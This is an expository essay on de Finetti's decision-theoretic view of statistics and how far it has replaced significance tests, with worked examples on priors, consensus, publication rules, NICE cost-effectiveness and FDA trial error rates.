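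In the standard theory of tests and estimates, statisticians look for conclusions that hold whatever the unknown quantities are. De Finetti read the theory as a search for conclusions that hold whatever anybody believes about those quantities. The theorems stay the same, because if one rule has a smaller risk than another in every state of the world, its average risk is smaller under any prior, and everyone prefers it. Conversely, if everyone prefers it whatever their prior, its risk must be smaller in every state, since "everyone" includes people who are certain of one state and consider only the risk there.

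He thought the standard guarantees were weak because they allow for every conceivable opinion, and that people could strengthen them by considering fewer opinions. The standard theory keeps all seven rules in the table, even the rule of withholding every batch, because that rule is best for someone certain that the batch is bad. The contract has to satisfy only two people, which removes three of the rules.

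### When opinions come together

De Finetti expected that people could often easily agree on a rule, because experience brings opinions closer. Suppose two gamblers judge the tosses of a coin exchangeable. The trusting one starts as if he had already seen 10 heads in 20 tosses, and the suspicious one as if he had seen 8 heads in 10. After *m* heads in *n* tosses, their probabilities for heads on the next toss are (10 + *m*)/(20 + *n*) and (8 + *m*)/(10 + *n*).

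| Heads they have both seen | Trusting gambler | Suspicious gambler |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 7 in 10 tosses | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| 70 in 100 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 700 in 1,000 | 0.696 | 0.701 |

De Finetti quoted Cornfield's view that the objectivity of science amounts to this kind of agreement. The American mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general version in 1962. If two people agree about which events have probability zero, each is certain that their forecasts of future observations will converge. *Two perspectives on consensus for (Bayesian) inference and decisions* shows that consensus does not require data from repeated trials of the same kind, but that the kind of consensus depends on the size of the community.

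The coin example shows why the size of the community matters. A third gambler might start as if he had seen 50,000 heads in 100,000 tosses. After 700 heads in 1,000, he still gives heads a probability of 0.502. He will eventually agree with the others, but an unlimited community always includes somebody more stubborn, so at no point does everybody agree. The theorem also does not specify how long any two people will take to agree.

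People's probabilities can even move apart on the same evidence if they disagree about how it was produced. Suppose two buyers both give a batch a 0.50 probability of being bad, and the maker reports that none of his 25 lamps failed. The first buyer trusts the report, so his probability falls to 0.17. The second believes that a maker with a bad batch always hides the failures, while a maker with a good batch reports honestly. For him, a clean report is certain if the batch is bad and has probability 0.36 if it is good, so his probability rises to 0.74. After a second clean report on the same batch, their probabilities are 0.04 and 0.89. Both have applied Bayes' theorem correctly. Only evidence that both interpret alike, such as a test by somebody they both trust, will bring their probabilities together.

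### Priors for people with no opinion

Many statisticians hoped to avoid disagreement by giving everyone the same prior, one that expresses no opinion. The British statistician Maurice Kendall wrote that someone with no knowledge of the prior probabilities could only make them all equal. De Finetti answered that equal probabilities are as definite an opinion as any other. He wrote that not knowing the temperature is different from believing it is zero degrees, and zero means different things in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

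The scale matters just as much for probabilities. Suppose someone knows only that a type of lamp lasts between 1,000 and 3,000 hours on average. If he spreads his probability evenly over the hours, he gives a probability of 0.50 to an average below 2,000. He could also describe the lamps by how many a socket uses in 6,000 hours, which is between two and six. An average life below 2,000 hours then means more than three lamps, and if he spreads his probability evenly over the number of lamps, he gives this a probability of 0.75. He knows the same thing in both cases, but he has to choose a scale.

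An even spread of probability also has consequences that few people would accept. If it covers all percentages of defective lamps, it gives a 50% probability that more than half of the batch is defective. After three failures in 25, it gives the next lamp a probability of 4/27, or 0.148, of failing, whereas the maker gives 0.058. De Finetti accepted that someone might have good reasons to adopt such a prior in a particular case, but he objected to presenting it as the absence of an opinion.

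### Default priors and the subjectivist reply

The American statistician James Berger made the best-known case for default priors, which statisticians choose by a formal rule rather than by asking for opinions. In *The case for objective Bayesian analysis*, Berger (2006) recommended such formal methods but warned against careless ones. He agreed that no data analysis is truly objective. But scientists and regulators want statistics to look objective, and the scientists who test a new drug mostly work for the company that makes it. Getting good priors from people is also hard. In one study of fuel economy with about 3,000 unknown quantities, Berger found that even engineers with statistical training at first gave ranges that were much too narrow, and the priors of different experts almost never overlapped.

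His main example came from the psychiatrist Mossman, who wanted a 95% interval for the probability that a patient with a positive test has the disease. That probability depends on three proportions: how common the disease is, how often the test detects it, and how often the test wrongly flags a healthy person. Berger gave each proportion a prior devised by Jeffreys, which amounts to adding half a success and half a failure to the data. A computer draws the three proportions at random from their posteriors, combines them by Bayes' theorem, and repeats this 10,000 times. The interval leaves out the lowest and highest 2.5% of the results.

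In simulations with 20 people behind each proportion, Berger's intervals missed the true value between 4.7% and 5.6% of the time in the three cases he listed. A standard method missed between 0.2% and 4.4% of the time, and its intervals were longer on average. Mossman could run Berger's method on a spreadsheet. This is good evidence that a default prior can give frequentists the dependable error rates they want.

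Berger admitted that such methods can be incoherent. Suppose a thermometer's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 degree. Under the usual default prior, the true temperature has probability 1/2 of being below the reading, whatever the reading is. An opponent can pick any number, say 20, and bet at even odds that the truth is below the reading whenever the reading is above 20. He then has a better than even chance of winning each bet, whatever the true temperature. If it is 20 or less, he wins every bet. If it is 21, the reading exceeds 20 with probability 0.84 and exceeds 21 with probability 0.50, so he wins 59% of his bets.

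Berger concluded that a report cannot be expected to protect against such opponents. He added that subjectivists are incoherent in practice too. An expert can answer only a few questions, so the statistician fills in the rest of the prior with a convenient shape. Asking the expert for a range of values would almost certainly produce a different prior from asking the same expert to predict future data. This is true, but both priors at least roughly represent an opinion that somebody holds.

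The British statistician Michael Goldstein defended the subjectivist side in the same issue of the journal. In *Subjectivity and objectivity in Bayesian statistics* (2006), his reply to the discussion, he granted that default priors have practical advantages because they simplify an already hard job. Tony O'Hagan, in *Science, subjectivity and software* (2006), called "objective" Bayesian methods a "dangerous heresy", although he accepted priors with little information in them as a practical tool. Draper, in *Coherence and calibration* (2006), argued that all Bayesian work is subjective, and that whether a default prior gives well-calibrated answers depends on a person's judgment of how past data relate to future data.

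Other participants thought the gap was small. Kass (2006) wrote in *Kinds of Bayesians* that Berger and Goldstein would very likely reach similar conclusions from the same data, and Berger, in his *Rejoinder* (2006), found little to disagree with in Goldstein's paper.

With few data, however, the choice of prior can matter a great deal. Suppose that none of 20 people sampled has a disease. With Jeffreys' prior, the estimated share of people who have it is 0.5/21, or 2.4%. If a test detects 90% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people, the probability that a patient with a positive result has the disease is about 0.18. A doctor who knows that one person in 10,000 has the disease would put that probability at about 0.0009. Berger would tell her to use what she knows, since he considered both kinds of analysis indispensable. Subjectivists worry that a default method makes it easy for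 her to ignore that knowledge.

### Why two people may have no compromise

The maker and the buyer could compromise on a limit of two failures because they disagreed only about probabilities. Compromise is much harder for people who also disagree about what the outcomes are worth. Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that two such people generally have no coherent compromise except to adopt one person's view entirely, if the compromise must rank one option above another whenever both people do.

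Suppose two partners in a lamp shop could get 1,000 dollars, a week's holiday, or nothing, and both like the money best. The older partner thinks a batch of lamps has a 0.2 probability of being bad, and likes the holiday as much as a 0.2 chance of the money. For the younger partner, both figures are 0.8.

Suppose a ticket wins the holiday if the batch is good. The older partner thinks it is worth a 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 chance of the money, and the younger thinks it is worth 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so both would swap it for a 0.20 chance of the money. If they average their numbers, using 0.5 for both, the ticket is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and they would refuse a swap that both of them want.

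No other compromise does better. Let *p* be its probability that the batch is bad and *u* the value it puts on the holiday. Since both partners value the ticket at 0.16, the compromise must as well, so (1 − *p*)*u* = 0.16. Both partners also find a certain holiday exactly as good as winning the money if the batch is bad, because the older values each at 0.2 and the younger values each at 0.8. Hence *u* = *p*, and

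*p*(1 − *p*) = 0.16.

The only solutions are 0.2 and 0.8, which are the two partners themselves.

The partners could instead add up their expected utilities with equal weights, which respects everything they agree on. But in the total, the holiday is worth 0.68 of the money if the batch is bad and 0.32 if it is good, because the younger partner, who likes holidays, has more influence in the state he thinks more likely. A person who is coherent in Savage's sense values a holiday the same whether the batch is good or bad. *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* allows values to vary with the state, as long as they can still be separated from the probabilities, and finds that the conditions for a compromise remain very restrictive.

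The theorem counts against the idea that a committee can behave like one of de Finetti's coherent persons, with its own probability and utility. It is less of a problem for his multisubjective theory, which does not give the group a prior. The partners can still discard any plan that both expect to be worse than another, then bargain over the rest or take turns.

### The best report and the best decision

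Someone reporting to readers can often avoid a compromise, because each reader can act on their own opinion. *A Model of Scientific Communication* (Andrews and Shapiro, 2021) compares two ways of judging a report. In the first, every reader must act on the number in the report. In the second, each reader uses the report to update their own prior and then does what seems best to them.

Their main example is a trial of deworming drugs, whose results governments use to decide whether to subsidize the drugs. Everyone accepts that the drugs do not reduce children's weight, yet in a 1996 trial, 15 children who took the drug gained 0.9 kilograms on average and 14 who took a placebo gained 1.0, a difference of −0.1. If governments had to act on the estimate, the analyst should report zero instead, because zero is certain to be closer to the truth. But a difference of −0.5 would be stronger evidence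 against a large benefit than −0.1 is, and readers who see only zero cannot tell which occurred. Readers can replace a negative number with zero themselves, so the raw figure is more useful to them. The trial's investigators published both averages.

The best rules for deciding and for reporting can conflict completely. Suppose a trial finds two treatments equally successful, and the analyst may report only one treatment or "inconclusive". If doctors had to obey the report, the analyst should toss a coin between the treatments, since "inconclusive" leaves patients untreated. But a doctor who already leaned towards one treatment would rather know about the tie. Andrews and Shapiro proved that in this problem, every rule that is admissible for decisions is inadmissible for communication, and vice versa.

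They also considered audiences in which, for any two opinions, somebody holds each opinion in between. They found that for such audiences, under mild conditions, a rule that minimises the largest expected loss among readers who must obey it also does so among readers who think for themselves. This is because the reader who is hardest to serve already finds the recommended action best, so a fuller report would not help that reader. It would still help the others, so this result is a weak reason to publish only a recommendation.

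When space allows, a report can include everything in the data that bears on the unknown quantity, and such a report is at least as good for every reader as any other. For the lamps, the number of failures is enough, so de Finetti's maker would publish "3 of 25" and let the buyer work out 0.79.

Readers' disagreements also affect which experiment to run. *Learning What to Learn* (2025) considers a researcher who has observational data that may be biased and can add an experiment, when readers differ over how much bias they suspect. It proposes a design that keeps each group's loss from being proportionally much larger than it would be under the best design for that group. Planning for the worst case would instead mean planning for the most suspicious readers, who give the observational data almost no weight.

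### Which findings to publish

Readers cannot study everything, so journals have to choose. Frankel and Kasy (2022), in *Which Findings Should Be Published?*, assumed that publishing a result has a cost *c*, such as the attention it takes from other work, and that readers act on their average estimate with a squared-error loss. Suppose readers expect an effect of *μ*, with a standard deviation of *σ*, and a study with standard error *S* finds *X*. Publishing moves their estimate by (*X* − *μ*) × *σ*² / (*σ*² + *S*²) and saves them the square of that amount. The journal should therefore publish if

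|*X* − *μ*| ≥ (1 + *S*²/*σ*²)√*c*.

For example, suppose doctors expect a drug to lower blood pressure by 5 points, with a standard deviation of 2, and that changing their estimate by 1 point is just enough to justify publishing a study. A study with a standard error of 1 is then worth publishing if its estimate is below 3.75 or above 6.25. An estimate of 5 is five standard errors from zero, so any significance test would reject "no effect", but it would leave the doctors' estimate unchanged. An estimate of zero should be published because it would change what doctors do.

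Because of this selection, the published estimates will average about 6.9 points if the drug's true effect is 6. Frankel and Kasy proved that the usual estimates and intervals stay valid only if a journal ignores the findings when it chooses what to publish. They also found that precise studies that confirm expectations can be worth publishing, because they protect readers from being misled by noisy results later.

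The model gives the journal and its readers a common prior, so it leaves out de Finetti's problem. A reader who expected no effect would raise their expectation from 0 to 4 after seeing the estimate of 5 that the journal rejected as unsurprising. Kasy (2021) concluded in *Of Forking Paths and Tied Hands* that statistics needs foundations that go beyond decision theory for a single person.

Jagadeesan and Viviano (2025), in *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind*, kept the common prior but added researchers who want to be published. Before it begins, the blood-pressure study has a 58% chance of passing the journal's limits, so a researcher will not run it if it costs her 70% of what a publication is worth to her. To attract the study, the journal would have to publish any estimate more than about 0.9 points from 5, including some that are not worth readers' attention. The journal may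 do better to accept a cheaper, less accurate study.

Researchers may also adjust their results to get past a limit, even though doing so has some downside for them. Jagadeesan and Viviano found that the journal should then raise the limit above which it always publishes, and publish results just below it with a probability that increases as they get closer to it. Some researchers still adjust their results slightly under the best rule, because deterring all of them would mean publishing too many results that change no decisions. This conclusion assumes that readers take every published number at face value. A reader who suspected the adjustments could discount the results, as the second buyer did with the maker's clean reports.

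## Where tests have been replaced by decision analysis

Business was the easiest place to replace tests with decisions, because a manager usually knows how a result will be used. The same firm pays for the information, makes the choice and bears the loss, whereas journal editors have to guess what readers will do with a result. Robert Schlaifer, who taught at Harvard Business School, published a textbook of probability and statistics for business decisions in 1959. De Finetti praised its "miraculous freshness" the next year, though he called it elementary.

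In 1961 Schlaifer and his colleague Howard Raiffa published *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, which supplied the mathematics for decision analysis. They recommended priors that keep the same mathematical form after new data, so that a person can update by adding new results to imagined earlier ones. They also gave formulas for calculating a sample's value before drawing it.

A manager doesn't need anyone else to accept his prior, but public bodies choose for millions of people and have to defend their choices. De Finetti still expected his approach to reach them. He wrote in 1960 that people who learned to use it for business choices would come to see regional and national planning the same way.

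### Paying for treatments

Health economics has gone furthest in replacing significance tests with decision analysis. Claxton argued in *The irrelevance of inference* (1999) that a health service should adopt the treatment with the highest expected net benefit, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. In his view, uncertainty matters only for deciding whether to pay for more research.

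Net benefit puts health and money on one scale. Health economists in Britain measure health in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as one QALY, and a year in a state that people value half as much counts as half. *Value-adaptive clinical trial designs for efficient delivery of publicly funded trials* defines net benefit as the expected QALYs multiplied by the most the health service will pay for one QALY, minus the expected cost.

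Suppose a new heart drug costs 4,000 pounds more per patient than the old one. In a trial, patients who took it gained 0.20 more quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) on average, with a standard error of 0.15. The gain is only 1.33 standard errors from zero, so the usual test does not reject "no effect". If the health service will pay 30,000 pounds for a QALY, the gain is worth 6,000 pounds and the expected net benefit is 2,000 pounds per patient. With 10,000 future patients, a service that waits for a statistically significant result gives up 20 million pounds of expected benefit, or about 670 QALYs.

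If the service had no strong opinion before the trial, there is still a probability of 0.33 that the drug is not worth its price, and in that case the average shortfall is about 2,950 pounds per patient. The expected loss from adopting it is therefore about 970 pounds per patient, or 9.7 million pounds in all. No research on the question can be worth more than that. A second trial of the same size would be worth about 5.1 million pounds, so the service should pay for one that costs 2 million. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* defines the value of research as de Finetti did.

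Whether to run a second trial depends on the number of patients. If only 200 people will ever need the drug, perfect information is worth 194,000 pounds, and the service should adopt the drug without a second trial. A conventional sample size calculation would give the same trial size however many people need the drug.

Claxton's two questions become harder to separate when adopting a treatment makes it impossible to study, since patients may refuse to join a trial if they can get the drug without one. Suppose the service could run the second trial only by withholding the drug for two years from 1,000 patients a year, losing 4 million pounds of expected benefit. The trial would be worth about 4.1 million pounds to the remaining 8,000 patients, or about 2.1 million after subtracting its cost of 2 million. This is less than the benefit lost, so the service should adopt the drug at once. Later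 work at the University of York, where Claxton is a professor, examines these links between approval, research and the price of a new treatment.

The University of York's *Characterising uncertainty and value of information in health care decisions* describes how public bodies took up the approach. They paid for two pilot studies, and Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service on what to fund, paid to set up a Decision Support Unit. The Medical Research Council and the health service's research programme funded further applications. NICE's committees now weigh the cost of each extra quality-adjusted life year (QALY) and the uncertainty around it, and do not require a gain to be statistically significant.

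This is the clearest case of the replacement de Finetti wanted, but it covers only part of a drug's path to patients. By the time NICE considers a drug, a regulator has usually licensed it, and getting the licence usually requires passing a significance test. Calculating what research is worth also remains less common than calculating cost-effectiveness. *Methods for Specifying the Target Difference in a Randomised Controlled Trial*, a review of how researchers plan the size of trials, notes that the economic method needs strong assumptions, such as how many doctors will use the treatment and what it will cost.

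### How strict a drug trial should be

Drug regulators can approve a useless drug or reject a useful one. They normally require alpha, the probability that a useless drug passes its trial, to be at most 2.5%, whatever the disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, instead looked for the trial design that minimizes expected harm to patients, taking the harms from a study of the burden of disease in the United States.

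A simplified version shows how the disease affects the answer. Suppose a cancer drug has a 0.35 probability of working. If it works, it adds three months to each patient's life, and if not, its side effects take away two. By the lamp maker's formula, the regulator should approve the drug when the likelihood ratio in its favour exceeds (0.65 × 2) / (0.35 × 3), or 1.24. In a trial large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting a useful drug at an alpha of 2.5%, this limit gives an alpha of 4.6%. If patients already have good treatments and the drug would add only 0.3 months, the limit rises to 12.4 and alpha falls to 0.8%.

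The best alpha also depends on the size of the trial. With half as many patients, it is 11% for the first drug. A smaller trial is attractive when the disease kills quickly, because patients outside the trial die while it recruits. Isakov and colleagues therefore chose the size and the error rate together. For pancreatic cancer, which had no effective treatment, they found a best alpha between 23.9% and 27.8%. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, which is stricter than the usual rule.

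The same method gives striking results for ten cancer trials that were already under way.

| Trial | Patients planned | Alpha planned | Patients by the method | Alpha by the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer | 400 | 5% | 104 | 47.5% |
| Advanced prostate cancer | 1,224 | 2.5% | 676 | 20.4% |
| Colon cancer | 2,500 | 2.5% | 2,232 | 2.3% |
| Early prostate cancer | 464 | 2.5% | 418 | 0.9% |

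The glioblastoma trial would pass nearly half of all useless drugs, along with 90% of the useful ones. Whether that is sensible depends on the inputs. The calculation uses a 35% probability that a cancer drug works, based on the record of past drugs. For late-stage brain cancer in general, the best alpha is then 48%, with 152 patients. If 80% of drugs are assumed useless instead of 65%, the best alpha falls to 19% and the trial needs 268 patients. If useless drugs had no side effects, the method would approve most drugs after hardly any testing. These results are good reason to think that 2.5% is too strict for the deadliest cancers, but they don't establish what should replace it. *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis* (Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues, 2023) has since applied the same approach.

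### The American regulator's draft

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has moved much further towards de Finetti on probabilities than on losses. In January, it published *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), draft advice for companies that want to base their main conclusion on a Bayesian analysis. The FDA had promised the draft to the industry in an agreement on the fees companies pay for reviews, and it had not published a final version by early December.

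Under the FDA's draft, a company declares success when Pr(*d* > *a*) > *c*, where *d* is the drug's effect, *a* is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit and *c* is the probability required. The FDA describes several ways to choose *c*. A company can set it so that a useless drug passes at most 2.5% of the time, as in an ordinary trial. If the prior accurately sums up what people know beforehand, the company and the agency can instead decide whether a 1 − *c* probability that the drug does not work is small enough. A third way is to state the loss from each mistake and choose the *c* that minimises the expected loss.

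The FDA thus allows companies to specify losses but does not ask them to. It does ask them to justify the prior, fix it in advance, and simulate how the trial would perform if the prior were wrong. Yet any value of *c* implies a ratio of losses. A regulator who approves a drug whenever its probability of working exceeds 0.975 acts as if approving a useless drug were 39 times as bad as rejecting a useful one, since 0.975 / 0.025 = 39. Under the draft, a company can adopt that ratio without discussing it.

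The draft uses two of de Finetti's ideas without naming him. The FDA defines exchangeability and advises companies to assume it for groups of patients only if they have no reason to expect the drug to work better in one group than another. It also explains that, in a Bayesian analysis, false positives are measured by the share of positive conclusions that are wrong, which the lamp maker could not get from alpha.

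The draft also covers sceptical priors, which express doubt about large effects, and enthusiastic priors, which express some belief in a benefit. The FDA thinks a sceptical prior is natural after several similar drugs have failed, although companies have not normally used one. A sceptical prior can also keep a trial from ending too soon when early results look good, and an enthusiastic prior can do the same when they look bad.

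The choice of prior can decide whether a drug passes. Suppose a trial measures how far a drug lowers blood pressure, with a standard error of 2 points, and the company needs a probability of 0.975 that the drug works. The sceptical prior in the table is centred on no effect and the enthusiastic one on a 5-point reduction. Both have a standard deviation of 2 points, so each has as much weight as the trial.

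| | No strong opinion | Sceptical prior | Enthusiastic prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the drug works if the trial shows 5 points | 0.994 | 0.961 | 0.9998 |
| Probability that the drug works if the trial shows 3 points | 0.933 | 0.856 | 0.998 |
| Chance that a useless drug passes | 2.5% | 0.3% | 39% |

Anyone who really holds the enthusiastic prior should accept a 39% chance that a useless drug passes, because they think a useless drug very unlikely, but a regulator who suspects that the company chose the prior to suit itself should not. The FDA's remedy is to discount the outside evidence, which means giving it less weight. If the enthusiastic prior has a standard deviation of 4 instead of 2, a useless drug passes only 6% of the time. The FDA recommends discounting when companies use results from adults to support a trial in children, since the adult data could otherwise be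 enough to show that the drug works, whatever the results in children.

In a March 2026 commentary, *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek welcomed the draft. They called its treatment of alpha a major break with the past, since the FDA no longer insists on controlling alpha when a prior carries real information. They also preferred the FDA's description of a prior as information from before the study to the usual description of it as a belief. De Finetti would have replied that somebody still has to judge how far that information applies to the new patients. The FDA accepts this when it suggests that companies may formally question experts about how much of the earlier information to borrow.

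### What most trials and journals do

Few trials have replaced tests with decision analysis. *Current status of Bayesian clinical trials for oncology, 2020* found 59,973 cancer trials in a public registry, of which 225, or 0.4%, used a Bayesian design. Of these 225, 95.1% were in the early phases, when researchers look for a safe dose or a first sign of benefit, before a company asks for approval.

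Researchers who write down a loss function often still use error rates. *Analysis of phase II methodologies for single-arm clinical trials with multiple endpoints* describes how Berry and Ho built on Raiffa and Schlaifer's work to decide, at each look at the data, whether to stop or continue a trial. *Bayesian adaptive decision-theoretic designs for multi-arm multi-stage clinical trials* applies a similar method to exercise programmes for women having chemotherapy for breast cancer. Under its loss function, a programme counts as better than usual care only if it raises the share of patients whose tumours disappear by more than 10 percentage points. The researchers also checked that the design had "adequate frequentist properties".

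In *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials*, Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson (2026) found that, without such a check, the design with the highest expected utility needed 14 to 26 patients per group, against 42 to 100 for the alternatives, but was much less likely to detect a useful drug. They then built a stricter threshold into the utility, which recovered some of the lost power.

They also argue that the usual calculation of a trial's sample size contains an unstated prior and loss. With a one-sided alpha of 5% and a 90% chance of detecting an effect a tenth as large as the standard deviation, the usual formula gives 857 observations. Someone who thinks the drug equally likely to work or not, considers false positives and false negatives equally bad, and wants to be right with probability 0.928 will also choose 857. The two sample sizes match for every other effect size as well, but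 the error rates differ. With those opinions, the best rule has false positive and false negative rates of 7.2% each, while the standard trial has a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 10%.

In journals, significance tests have survived decades of criticism. In a 2016 survey of biomedical research, David Chavalarias and colleagues read 99 full articles that contained data, of which 55 reported p-values and none used Bayesian methods. The same year, the American Statistical Association warned in a statement that a p-value does not measure the probability that a hypothesis is true, and that nobody should base a business or policy decision only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. The association mentioned decision theory as one of several alternatives and recommended none in particular.

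In 2019 an editorial in one of the American Statistical Association's journals urged researchers to stop using the words "statistically significant". The association's president then appointed a task force, partly to make clear that the editorial was not official policy. The task force's 2021 statement defended the proper use of p-values and significance tests. It also said that thresholds are useful when people have to act, and that whoever sets one should consider the consequences of a wrong decision. Neyman and Pearson recommended something close to this in 1933, but most researchers who use the 5% threshold still don't consider those consequences.

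### Why regulators keep error rates

One obstacle is that people disagree about the losses. NICE can use a price for a QALY because it is a single body responsible for a single budget. The right price also depends on what else the money would buy. *Assessing the potential of HTA to inform resource allocation decisions*, a study of Malawi, reports estimates of 3 to 116 dollars for each year of healthy life saved. A drug regulator has no budget from which to derive a price, and a dying patient, a healthy taxpayer and a drug company would each propose a different one. But this disagreement is a weak argument for the 2.5% threshold, which resolves it in the same way for pancreatic cancer and a mild rash.

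The worry about priors is more serious. Oke (2026), in *Dangers of Bayesian analyses and how to address them*, wants companies to derive priors from published research instead of the opinions of selected experts, and to express each prior as an amount of extra data so that critics can examine it like any other data. He also wants them to report an analysis without the prior and treat the Bayesian analysis as a supplement to the conventional one. These are sensible precautions, since a company gains from a favourable prior. De Finetti's theory suggests a simpler precaution, which is for the FDA to use its own probabilities, because it makes the decision. The company's prior is then at most evidence for the agency to weigh.

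I think the best reason to control error rates is that the approval rule affects which drugs companies choose to test. Suppose a trial costs 50 million dollars and approval is worth a billion. With an alpha of 2.5%, a company that tests a drug it knows to be useless can expect to earn 25 million from approval, so it will not run the trial. With the 26% alpha that suits pancreatic cancer, it can expect 260 million, so testing useless drugs becomes profitable. The 0.35 probability that a cancer drug works came from drugs that companies chose to test under the strict rule. Under a looser rule, more of the drugs would be useless, and the best alpha would then fall quickly, as the calculation for brain cancer shows.

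A decision analyst can account for how companies respond to a drug approval rule by choosing the rule in advance and estimating how many drugs they would submit under each possible rule. The regulator would then be minimising expected loss, as de Finetti advised, and would still publish an error rate and hold companies to it.
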